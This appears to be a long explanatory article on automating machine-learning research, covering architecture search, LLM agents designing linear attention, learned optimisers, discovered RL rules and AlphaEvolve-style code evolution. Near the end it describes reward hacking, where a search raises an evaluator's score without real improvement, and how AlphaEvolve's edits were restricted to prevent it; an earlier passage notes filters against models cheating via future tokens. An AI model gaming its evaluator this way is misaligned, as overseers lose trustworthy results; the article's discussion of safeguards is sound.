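The search strategy made some difference. Real and colleagues ran each of their searches five times, and both evolution and reinforcement learning beat random search. But the best of the DARTS team's 24 random architectures had an error of 3.29%, about half a percentage point worse than DARTS itself. Zoph and colleagues had also found random search only slightly worse than reinforcement learning in the NASNet space, and took this as a sign that the space was well constructed. They had built it from operations common in hand-designed networks, and the idea of repeating a cell came from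 those networks too. Much of the winning networks' quality therefore came from people, who had ruled out most of the bad designs in advance.

Researchers responded with fixed benchmarks. For NAS-Bench-101 (2019), a team at Google trained all of the roughly 423,000 networks in a small search space and published their accuracies. A search method can now look up a candidate's score in a table, so anyone can repeat an experiment hundreds of times on an ordinary computer. In such tests, evolution and some forms of Bayesian optimisation beat random search after enough trials. A table can only contain networks that somebody has already trained, so it is useful for comparing search methods but cannot reveal a new kind of architecture.

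### What engineers adopted

NAS had its clearest practical success in image networks that must run with little computation. For EfficientNet (2019), a search that weighed accuracy against computation found a small base network. Researchers then worked out a rule for enlarging it: each step multiplies depth by 1.2, width by 1.1 and image resolution by 1.15, roughly doubling the computation. For MobileNetV3, a network for phones from the same year, programs searched for the blocks and trimmed the layers, and engineers redesigned the computationally heavy first and last layers by hand.

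In 2017, researchers at Google designed the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, by hand rather than by search. The search spaces of the time did not include attention, the Transformer's central operation. For language, Zoph and Le's program could only combine addition, multiplication and four simple functions into recurrent cells, which process text word by word. In 2019, a different Google team ran an evolutionary search that started from the Transformer and found a variant with modest gains in translation, but developers mostly kept building on the original.

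### Language-model agents take up the problem

A language model can write an architecture as code, so it does not need a list of permitted operations. Two recent projects have used agents to improve linear attention. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token (a word or part of one) with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much work. Linear attention replaces this with a memory of fixed size, and the work grows only in proportion to length. In DeltaNet, a hand-designed version, the memory is a matrix $S$ that returns a value for a given key:

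$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

For each token, the model looks up the key $k_t$ in memory, compares the result with the correct value $v_t$, and corrects part of the error. The number $\beta_t$ determines how much of the error it corrects.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system built to improve on the DeltaNet architecture. One agent proposes a change and writes the code, drawing on earlier results and on notes from about 100 research papers. A second trains the new model and fixes errors, and a third analyses the outcome for the next round. Each design's score is the average of its improvement in training loss, its improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's rating of the design.

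A model's training loss can be misleadingly low if its calculation for each token uses the tokens after it, because those include the word it is supposed to predict. The program therefore discards any candidate whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's. In later tests, it also changes the end of a text and checks that the model's internal values for the beginning stay the same.

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments with models of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the candidates beat DeltaNet, a hand-designed model. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and classed 105 as state of the art. They trained five at 1.3 billion parameters, alongside DeltaNet and two other hand-designed models, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2. The best of the five had an average accuracy of 52.01% over 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2.

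The phrase "105 state-of-the-art architectures" describes results from the team's own tests of models with 340 million parameters, trained on far less text than a commercial model. The gains at 1.3 billion parameters are small. Gated DeltaNet scored 6.6 points below DeltaNet on one benchmark of yes-or-no questions, a gap that alone shifts a 14-test average by almost half a point. The five models beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search and 0.29 points on six new ones. Xu and colleagues cite the second figure as evidence against overfitting, but the drop suggests that part of the gain was specific to the search benchmarks.

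The new models also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet could have trained on more in the computing time the new models used.

Losses and benchmark scores in the pool of best candidates kept improving late in the run. This is stronger evidence of progress than the result Xu and colleagues stress, that the number of discoveries grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. A steady success rate against a fixed standard would produce the same line even if later designs were no better than earlier ones. Design rules drawn from the 105 winners also improved three hand-designed models, GLA by 2.05 points and the other two by 0.35 or less.

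Most of the ideas were recombinations. A language model traced 52% of the design components to the research papers, 38% to the system's own experiments and 10% to original invention. Among the 105 winning designs, it traced 7% of the components to original invention.

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 16 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent received a profile in a different discipline, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems, and kept its notes private but shared its results. The program gave turns to agents with good recent results and to those that had had few turns. Liu and colleagues describe two other 2026 systems, AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design, as pooling designs from agents that search independently.

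In 80 rounds, the team produced 63 trained candidates of about 150 million parameters. It started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a newer and stronger relative of DeltaNet. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector to the matrix memory. The vector supplies the same background information for every key. The model corrects the vector first, then uses the matrix to fit the remaining error. Four agents contributed to this design. One of their intermediate versions corrected the matrix first, which improved word prediction but weakened retrieval and common-sense reasoning, so another agent reversed the order.

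The comparison was stricter than ASI-Arch's, because each model received the same amount of computation instead of the same amount of text. At 1.3 billion parameters, Context-First DeltaNet came first in every category:

| 1.3-billion-parameter model | Common-sense accuracy | Synthetic retrieval | Real-world retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 53.73% | 54.99% | 33.17% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 52.65% | 66.86% | 32.52% |
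| Context-First DeltaNet | 54.53% | 67.29% | 33.41% |

The lead in retrieval is much smaller on the full synthetic test than on the quick substitute used during the search. On the substitute, the score rose from 28.9% to 50.0%. On the full test, it rose from 25.8% to 29.8% at the same model size, and by less than half a percentage point at 1.3 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues also tested what made the team effective. The full team's best design had a combined score of 1.04, on a scale where Gated DeltaNet-2 scores zero. The best design scored 0.54 when the agents had no disciplinary profiles, 0.56 when they had no private notes and 0.76 when they took turns in a fixed order. Each figure is the best result of a single search, so luck could explain some of the differences.

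### The choices that stayed with people

NAS automated the choice of how a network's operations are connected, within a search space that people had designed. Agents have since taken over writing the operations themselves. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a first architecture and the search space around it, and a conventional NAS method then searches that space. If this works broadly, it automates the design of the search space, which had contributed most to the earlier results.

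People still choose the task and the measure of success. In *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), another such system, agents propose the designs while the task, evaluator and metric stay fixed. The choice of metric affects which architecture wins. When Liu and colleagues scored candidates only on predicting text, the winner did better on one of the two prediction tests but worse on the other, and worse on retrieval and common-sense questions.

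People also supplied the training method. The agents in Liu and colleagues' study could redesign a model's memory, but every candidate trained with the same optimiser and settings.

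## Can a search find the learning algorithm itself?

People designed gradient descent and its variants, and the architecture searches used these methods unchanged. Meta-learning moves the design of the learning algorithm into the outer loop. Researchers use the term both for learning a starting point from which ordinary gradient descent can learn a new task quickly and for finding the learning rule itself, also called the update rule.

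### Learning where to start

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, a method for learning a starting point. The aim is a network that can, for example, recognise a Segway after seeing only a few pictures of one, because it has practised on many other small recognition tasks. The method alternates between two steps. It first adapts the current starting weights $\theta$ to each task $i$ with a gradient step on a few examples:

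$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

It then measures each adapted network's loss on fresh examples from the same task, and moves the starting weights so that these losses fall:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta'_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The second formula needs a gradient of a gradient, because $\theta'_i$ depends on $\theta$ through the first step.

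This can give a very different result from training one model on all the tasks together. For example, suppose a model has a single weight $w$, the two tasks have losses $w^2$ and $4(w-10)^2$, and $\alpha = 0.1$. Ordinary training on both tasks ends at $w = 8$, where their total loss is lowest, while MAML ends at $w = 2$.

| Starting weight | Total loss before adapting | Total loss after one step on each task |
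|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 41.6 |
| 2 | 260 | 12.8 |

The second task has a steep slope, so one step moves the weight from 2 to 8.4, most of the way to that task's solution. The first task has a gentle slope, so the weight has to start close to that task's solution.

MAML set records in 2017 on two benchmarks for learning image classes from a few examples. It also sped up adaptation in reinforcement learning. But it did not change the update rule, which is still plain gradient descent.

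### Networks that compute the updates

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the rule with a neural network, called a learned optimiser:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t\big(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi\big)$$

Here $f$ is the loss of the model in training, and $g$ is a small recurrent network with its own weights $\phi$. The same small network updates every weight of the model, but it keeps a separate memory for each one, so an update can depend on earlier gradients. In the outer loop, the program uses this network to train a model, adds up the model's losses during training, and adjusts $\phi$ to lower the sum. Andrychowicz and colleagues made that adjustment with Adam, a hand-designed optimiser, and chose its learning rate by random search.

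The researchers meta-trained the optimiser on 100-step training runs of a network that reads handwritten digits and has one hidden layer of 20 units. It beat Adam and three other standard methods, each with a tuned learning rate. It still beat them when the runs lasted 200 steps, when the hidden layer had 40 units and when there were two hidden layers. It failed when the units used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, instead of the original sigmoid function, which squashes values smoothly into the range from 0 to 1.

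In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to overcome such failures with scale. Their program generated a huge variety of training tasks, from simple networks to Transformers. Meta-training used between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips at a time for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. Users of VeLO don't set a learning rate and enter only the number of training steps.

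VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. A single VeLO run beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a relative of Adam, on over 85% of the tasks. However, these tasks resembled the ones in meta-training, and Metz and colleagues listed failures on less familiar ones. VeLO fell behind on models above about 500 million parameters and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

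The later re-test was less favourable. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimisers at their default settings on four large tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on one of the four tasks. On ImageNet, its training loss was more than twice Adam's, though its validation loss was the lowest of the six optimisers.

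The number of steps the user enters also needed tuning. On one task, VeLO reached the target loss in time only when Rezk and colleagues entered three quarters of the full run's steps, and on another only when they entered the full number. Four tasks are a small sample, but the case for VeLO depended on such tasks, because the 4,000 TPU-months used to train it are worthwhile only if it saves computing on new work.

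### Evolving the rule as a program

A neural network that computes updates is hard to inspect. In symbolic search, each candidate is a short program that people can read. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to search for the whole learning algorithm, including the model. Each candidate has three functions: one sets up the memory, one makes a prediction from an example, and one runs after the program receives the correct answer. The functions can use 65 operations, such as multiplying a vector by a number. Real and colleagues chose operations that people typically learn by high school, and included no derivatives or machine-learning concepts.

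The search started from empty programs and used the same form of evolution as AmoebaNet. Good programs are extremely rare among the possible programs. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, with only the necessary operations allowed, only about one random program in ten million did as well as the standard method. Random search failed on anything harder, although it had nearly matched more sophisticated methods in architecture search.

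In one experiment, a fixed neural network labelled the data, and an evolutionary search had to find a program that reproduced the network's behaviour. With a single task, the winning program contained the network's weights as constants. With 100 tasks, each using different weights, no single set of constants could work, and the search produced backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating the gradient of every layer. The search space was still narrow, since it included only operations that small neural networks use.

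Real and colleagues then let the search use nearly the full list of operations to find programs that tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network. It used several known techniques that the search had rediscovered, such as scaling gradients to a fixed length and averaging the weights from different stages of training. A learning rate that falls over time emerged in all 30 repeats when training had to be fast, compared with 3 of 30 when there was more time.

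These were toy results even by 2020 standards, because the search space could not express a convolution. The researchers also had to work out by hand what the evolved code did. Some programs contained an expression that happened to equal a good learning rate on the search tasks, and the researchers had to replace it with a constant they could tune.

### Lion and its rivals

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran a later search intended to produce something engineers could use. They evolved only the optimiser, starting from AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers of large models used. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second and shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

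Each candidate trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip, and the whole search took about 3,000 TPU-days. Promising programs then had to beat AdamW on tasks 10 times larger, and after that on tasks 100 times larger. The best program divided an average of gradients by the square root of its own square, which leaves only its sign, plus or minus one. Chen and colleagues removed several leftovers by hand, including an arcsine that made no difference, and called the result Lion:

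$$u_t = \operatorname{sign}\big(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t\big)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,(u_t + \lambda w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient, $m_t$ is its running average (the momentum), $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ controls how much the weights shrink. By default, $\beta_1$ is 0.9 and $\beta_2$ is 0.99. Suppose a weight has momentum 0.2 and a new gradient of −1. The mixture is 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08, so the sign is positive and the weight moves down by $\eta$, apart from the shrinking. It would move as far if the momentum and gradient were both a thousand times smaller. Lion stores only one average per weight, so it needs less memory than AdamW.

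Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised accuracy on ImageNet by up to 2% and used up to five times less computing in one set of image experiments. Google also used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. But on the largest language datasets, Chen's team found no difference in how well the models predicted text, though models trained with Lion did slightly better on benchmarks.

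Lion did not displace AdamW for language models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned 11 optimisers with equal care. The optimisers that treat each weight separately, including Lion, were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW, measured by the training text needed to reach a given loss. Many earlier claims of a twofold gain came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Adjusting only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe could double its speed.

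The more serious challenger to AdamW is Muon, which was designed by people. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts each update so that it is about equally large in every direction. Wen and colleagues measured a speed-up over AdamW of up to 1.4 times for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. Some developers of very large models have still adopted it. Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of Muon, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as further examples.

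Muon's advantage also depends on whether it is measured by data or by training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a small-scale test, Muon beat AdamW in all 20 comparisons with equal data. By training time, Muon still led on images, but AdamW led on language because Muon's reference code spent over half the time computing updates. Wen and colleagues cite work in which better code cut the overhead to under 10%.

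### A rule for reinforcement learning

An agent that learns from rewards needs an optimiser and a rule for what to learn from each sequence of moves and rewards. Under most hand-designed rules, the agent learns to predict its future reward and uses the prediction to judge its moves. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues tried to let a program discover both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the prediction.

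A team at Google DeepMind then did this on a much larger scale, as Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) describe in *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* paper *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. Each agent outputs its choice of move and some extra predictions with no preset meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes a stretch of the agent's experience as input and sets a target for each output, and the agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets. The outer loop changes the meta-network so that agents trained this way collect more reward. The search therefore covers what agents learn from experience, while gradient descent still changes their weights. Some of the extra predictions came to indicate that large rewards were coming.

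The team discovered the rule Disco57 using 57 Atari video games. According to *Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, Disco57 scored 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. On this scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The score averages the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of a few extreme games.

The Atari comparison favours Disco57, because the outer loop had tuned it on the same games. Its results on other games are better evidence. New agents using the unchanged rule did well on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. A second version, Disco103, was tuned on a more varied set of environments and was stronger still. These results all come from games, so they provide little evidence about other uses of reinforcement learning, such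 as training language models.

It is also unclear whether a neural network is the best form for such a rule. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that the different ways of discovering one had hardly been compared.

### Why learned rules fail on unfamiliar tasks

The outer loop can overfit a rule to its training tasks by exploiting anything they have in common. The AutoML-Zero program that stored the answer as constants is an extreme case. Gradient descent can be expected to work on new tasks because a small enough step against the gradient lowers any smooth loss, but an update that a neural network computes has no such guarantee.

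Mistakes also build up over a run. Each update changes the weights used to compute the next gradient, so a slightly wrong rule can lead to situations that never arose in meta-training. When Metz and colleagues used VeLO on a language model with 100 million parameters, the values inside the model kept growing until the arithmetic lost precision and many runs failed. Shrinking the weights a little at each step solved the problem but added a setting that users had to tune.

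Disco103's results suggest that more varied tasks help, but they also add to the compute the outer loop needs. Researchers therefore use small models and short runs, and hope that the rule carries over to large ones. VeLO began to fail when models reached a certain size, and only a few of its meta-training tasks had used models even 5% that large. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem while searching for Lion. In about half of 50 searches, performance on a much larger task began to fall early on, while the score on the small tasks kept rising.

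One remedy is to have the optimiser learn less. *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) cut meta-training to 24 GPU-hours, but its optimiser also learned how to change the step size during a run, and it did not carry over to large models. Its successor, *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), left the step size to the user and rescaled every update to a standard size. It also used Muon's matrix adjustment.

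Celo2 needed only 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training, on images of eight by eight pixels. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters stably and performed at least as well as AdamW when the developers tried seven learning rates for each optimiser. This was the developers' own test, and VeLO's early results also looked good. Still, the language model was more than twice the size at which VeLO began to fail, and Celo2 used a tiny fraction of VeLO's meta-training.

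### How much of the rule people still write

Searches can now find update rules that compete with the best hand-designed ones, at least on benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, they can also determine what an agent should predict. Developers of the largest language models have mostly trained them with hand-designed optimizers, AdamW or Muon, so this kind of automation has affected practice less than automated tuning.

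People still designed the outer loops by hand, choosing the training tasks, the measure of success and, for symbolic search, the list of operations. They also supplied much of the answer. Lion's search began from AdamW, and when Chen and colleagues instead tried more than two million random programs, the best was still clearly worse than AdamW. Evolution did better by building on programs that already worked, but it inserted, deleted or altered one line at a time without any information about what the line was for.

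## What changed when language models began to write the candidate programs?

In the evolutionary search behind Lion, people wrote the rules for randomly mutating programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaEvolve* that such rules are hard to design and may miss important features of a problem. A language model can replace these rules. Because it has trained on large amounts of code and research, it can edit a program in ways that suit the program's purpose.

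In one project, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. Over 15 mutations, it replaced the Adam optimiser with AdamW, added random noise to help the search escape dead ends, and added a penalty that pushes values towards whole or half numbers, which make the resulting method exact. A random search would have had to find each of these changes by chance.

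As in architecture search, a language model also frees the search from a fixed list of operations, such as the 65 in AutoML-Zero.

### One generation, step by step

Before the search starts, the user writes a first program, which can be very crude, and marks the blocks of code that may change. The user also supplies an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. One generation of AlphaEvolve then goes as follows:

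1. **Sample.** The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. **Build the prompt.** The prompt contains these programs, their scores and instructions for making changes. The user can add equations or research papers.
3. **Edit.** A language model returns a list of replacements, each pairing a passage of the parent's code with new code to put in its place. For short programs, it can rewrite the whole thing.
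4. **Run.** The system applies the edit and runs the new program on a small test. If the user has set up harder tests, only programs that do well go on to them.
5. **Score.** The evaluation function measures the result.
6. **Store.** The new program and its scores go into the archive, where later generations can draw on them.

The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. The search makes progress only because the archive improves, which gives the model better examples to work from.

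The choice of parent in step 1 involves a trade-off. A search that always picks the best program can get stuck on one idea, and a search that picks at random wastes effort on poor ones. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe an open-source system from the company Sakana AI that can set this balance with one number:

$$p_i = \frac{r_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j} r_j^{-\alpha}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of picking program $i$, and $r_i$ is its rank, with 1 for the best. With four programs and $\alpha = 1$, the chances are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. Setting $\alpha$ to zero makes the chances equal, and setting it very high means the best program is almost always picked. A second option also gives less weight to programs that already have children, so a program with nine children gets a tenth of the weight it would have with none.

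ShinkaEvolve is also designed to avoid wasted runs. If a new program is very similar to one in the archive, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful before the system runs the program. The system can use several language models to propose edits, and it more often uses those whose edits have brought the largest improvements.

### From single functions to whole programs

According to Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, the approach became widely known through FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. FunSearch worked on mathematical problems such as bin packing, which means fitting items into as few containers as possible. Novikov and colleagues compare it with AlphaEvolve, its successor:

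| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerator chips at once |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | The strongest available, with a clear benefit |

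Before AlphaEvolve, other researchers had applied the same idea to parts of AI training. In Eureka (2023), by Ma, Liang and colleagues, a language model writes reward functions, the code that calculates an agent's reward in reinforcement learning. In DiscoPOP (2024), a language model writes loss functions for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers labelled to show which one people preferred. Both searches must train a model with each new function before scoring it.

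ShinkaEvolve also produced a loss function for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Training normally includes a penalty for uneven use, because the router can otherwise send few tokens to most of the experts. ShinkaEvolve started from an existing penalty and added a term that helps underused experts only when the routing has become too concentrated. In an award entry also titled *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2026) report that the search took 30 iterations and that the new loss improved accuracy across seven benchmarks when they trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters. These are the developers' own results, on a model far smaller than the leading ones.

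### AlphaEvolve inside Google

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of its Gemini language models, which AlphaEvolve itself runs on. Part of that training relies on a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. The kernel cuts the matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and the chip. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve rewrote that rule, scoring each version by how fast the kernel ran on real chips. Google had collected matrix shapes from users, and it used half of them to guide the search and the other half to test the result.

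Finding the new rule took days of automated experiments, compared with months of engineering work. The rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. These percentages imply that the kernel accounted for roughly 5% of training time, so speeding it up could have saved at most about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no new job can use those processors. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

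$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. A machine where the job would take half of each scores −3. One where it would take 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory scores −5.25, so the job goes to the first machine. The two fractions in the formula penalise uneven use, which leaves capacity stranded. After deploying the formula everywhere, Google measured that it recovered 0.7% of its total computing resources on average.

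Two other results were more limited. AlphaEvolve sped up an attention kernel by 32%, but only for one configuration of one model. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's TPU chips, although other design tools later independently found the same problem.

Google Cloud repeated the 23% and 1% figures when it offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, but gave no newer figure for Gemini's training. It also reported that the payments company Klarna had doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models and improved the model's quality. All of these numbers come from Google and its customers, and the later ones come from promotional pages that give little detail on how they were measured.

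### Comparison with simple sampling

These results show that the whole system works, but not which parts of it are necessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares elaborate pipelines with two simple methods. Independent sampling gives a language model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, puts a random selection of those that ran successfully into the next prompt, regardless of their scores, and repeats.

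They ran the comparison in four domains, each with its own kind of budget.

| Domain | Budget | Pipeline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds | 20 dollars of language-model use per problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling matched or beat it on 4 of 9, sequential sampling on 6 of 9 |
| Agent harnesses for competition mathematics | 50 harnesses for independent sampling, about 60 for ShinkaEvolve, up to 90 evaluations for ADAS | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | No clear difference between independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve |
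| Ten machine-learning competitions | 24 hours on one GPU | AIDE | Independent sampling matched or beat it on 2 of 10, sequential sampling on 6 of 10 |
| Ten programming contests | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | Each simple method beat it on 8 of 10 |

ADAS is an earlier system for designing agents, and AIDE is a pipeline built for machine-learning competitions. In every domain, at least one simple method matched or beat the pipeline.

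For the mathematical bounds, Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some individual results may be luck. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used its published results for comparison. Sequential sampling matched or beat those results on four of the nine problems, but AlphaEvolve did far better on one of the others, which was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, compared with 438 for both simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve. It probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the gap is weak evidence that its search method is better.

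Novikov and colleagues had tested a version of AlphaEvolve without evolution, which gave the language model the same starting program every time. It did clearly worse on both tasks they tried, including this sphere problem. The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because independent sampling was also the weaker of Gideoni's two methods on the mathematical bounds and the machine-learning competitions, and the stronger one, sequential sampling, does use earlier programs. Showing the model earlier attempts seems to help on some problems, while careful rules for choosing which attempts to show add little, at least at these budgets.

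Gideoni and colleagues expect the same at larger budgets. They cite a May 2026 paper by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose team includes several of AlphaEvolve's developers. The team found that a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems, on budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

ShinkaEvolve's developers do not mention the comparison in their later award entry, which still presents the system's efficiency as a main strength. Robert Lange, ShinkaEvolve's lead developer, helped Gideoni's team with the runs, so poor configuration of ShinkaEvolve is unlikely to explain the result. *CodeEvolve* (2025) provides some evidence that pipelines differ in quality, reporting that its own beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system on six of nine problems with matched budgets. But simple sampling could still do as well as many elaborate pipelines,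 even if some are better than others.

### What the prompt and the search space contribute

Some of ShinkaEvolve's apparent efficiency came from its prompt. In its best-known result, it packed 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 2.634 to 2.63586, and ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 after trying only about 150 programs. However, ShinkaEvolve's default prompt gave the best known value, suggested where to place larger and smaller circles, and named a suitable optimisation method. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with one that contained little more than the problem. ShinkaEvolve found its record packing in all three runs with the hints and in one of the three without them.

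Huang and colleagues found a similar effect when they traced which parts of a prompt most influenced the code a language model wrote. Example code and the instructions attached to it had the most influence. They then gave the model established algorithms as examples and used a very simple search that keeps one program and replaces it only when a new one does better. This method had a better average rank than six other methods based on language models in five of six settings.

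How people formulate the problem can matter even more, because it determines the best result that any search can reach. One of the nine mathematical problems is to find the lowest possible bound in an inequality from Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that it covered a wider class of functions and was easier to optimise. With the same budget of 20 dollars, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as the search had achieved with the old formulation.

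Architecture search had the same history. Once people had built a good search space, random search did nearly as well as sophisticated methods. Language models greatly widened the space of possible programs, but people still decide what those programs must produce. In the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *When AI Discovers The Next Transformer* (2026), Lange argues that systems such as AlphaEvolve optimise solutions to fixed problems, and that real scientific progress requires the problems to evolve as well.

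### Why the evaluator has to be fast and automatic

Language models produce many edits that fail or make a program worse, so these searches depend on testing many of them. Klarna's search went through nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, or about 12 an hour. At one program an hour, a person would need almost three years of full-time work to judge them all. Speed also matters because each generation builds on the scores of earlier ones. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, but only by spreading the work over many machines.

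Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, which rules out problems that require experiments by hand. The method suits kernels well partly because a computer can time a kernel in moments, and a faster one is clearly better.

The evaluator must also guard against reward hacking, in which a search raises the score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. Google reduced this risk by restricting what AlphaEvolve could change. The Gemini search could alter the tile sizes but not the multiplication itself, so a bad proposal could only make the kernel slower. The data-centre formula ranks only machines that another program has already identified as able to run the job. For the attention kernel, where AlphaEvolve could change more, the system tested each candidate on random inputs, and experts confirmed that the final code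 was correct for all possible inputs.

Agents are harder to evaluate because their scores vary from run to run. In the harness searches, each candidate answered 30 competition problems three times. The winning harnesses scored more than 10 percentage points lower on the next year's problems. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer lost only about 5 points, and it beat every harness the searches had selected. The new problems were probably harder, but the searches had also picked harnesses whose scores were inflated by luck.

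Each harness would have to answer every question more than 60 times to bring the random variation down to half a percentage point. Gideoni and colleagues instead retested only the most promising candidates, which took fewer runs. With this change, independent sampling found a harness that did about as well as taking the most common of ten answers. That is still a modest result, because an engineer can write the voting method in a few lines.

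### The work that remains with engineers

Language models now come up with the changes worth testing, the step that had limited program search. In the kernel work, this replaced months of effort by specialists. Engineers no longer have to list the permitted operations or write mutation rules, and they can apply the same system to a kernel, a loss function or a scheduling formula.

People still choose the problem, write the starting program and build the evaluator. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists the starting program and the evaluator as the two things every customer must provide. In the same post, an engineering director at the software company JetBrains says its engineers keep control of the benchmark, the review of new code and the decision to release it.

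Writing down the problem can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, describes experts who spent many months on this step. They often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing AlphaEvolve's first results, and then had to change the evaluator and start again.

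## How are prompts and skills improved without retraining the model?

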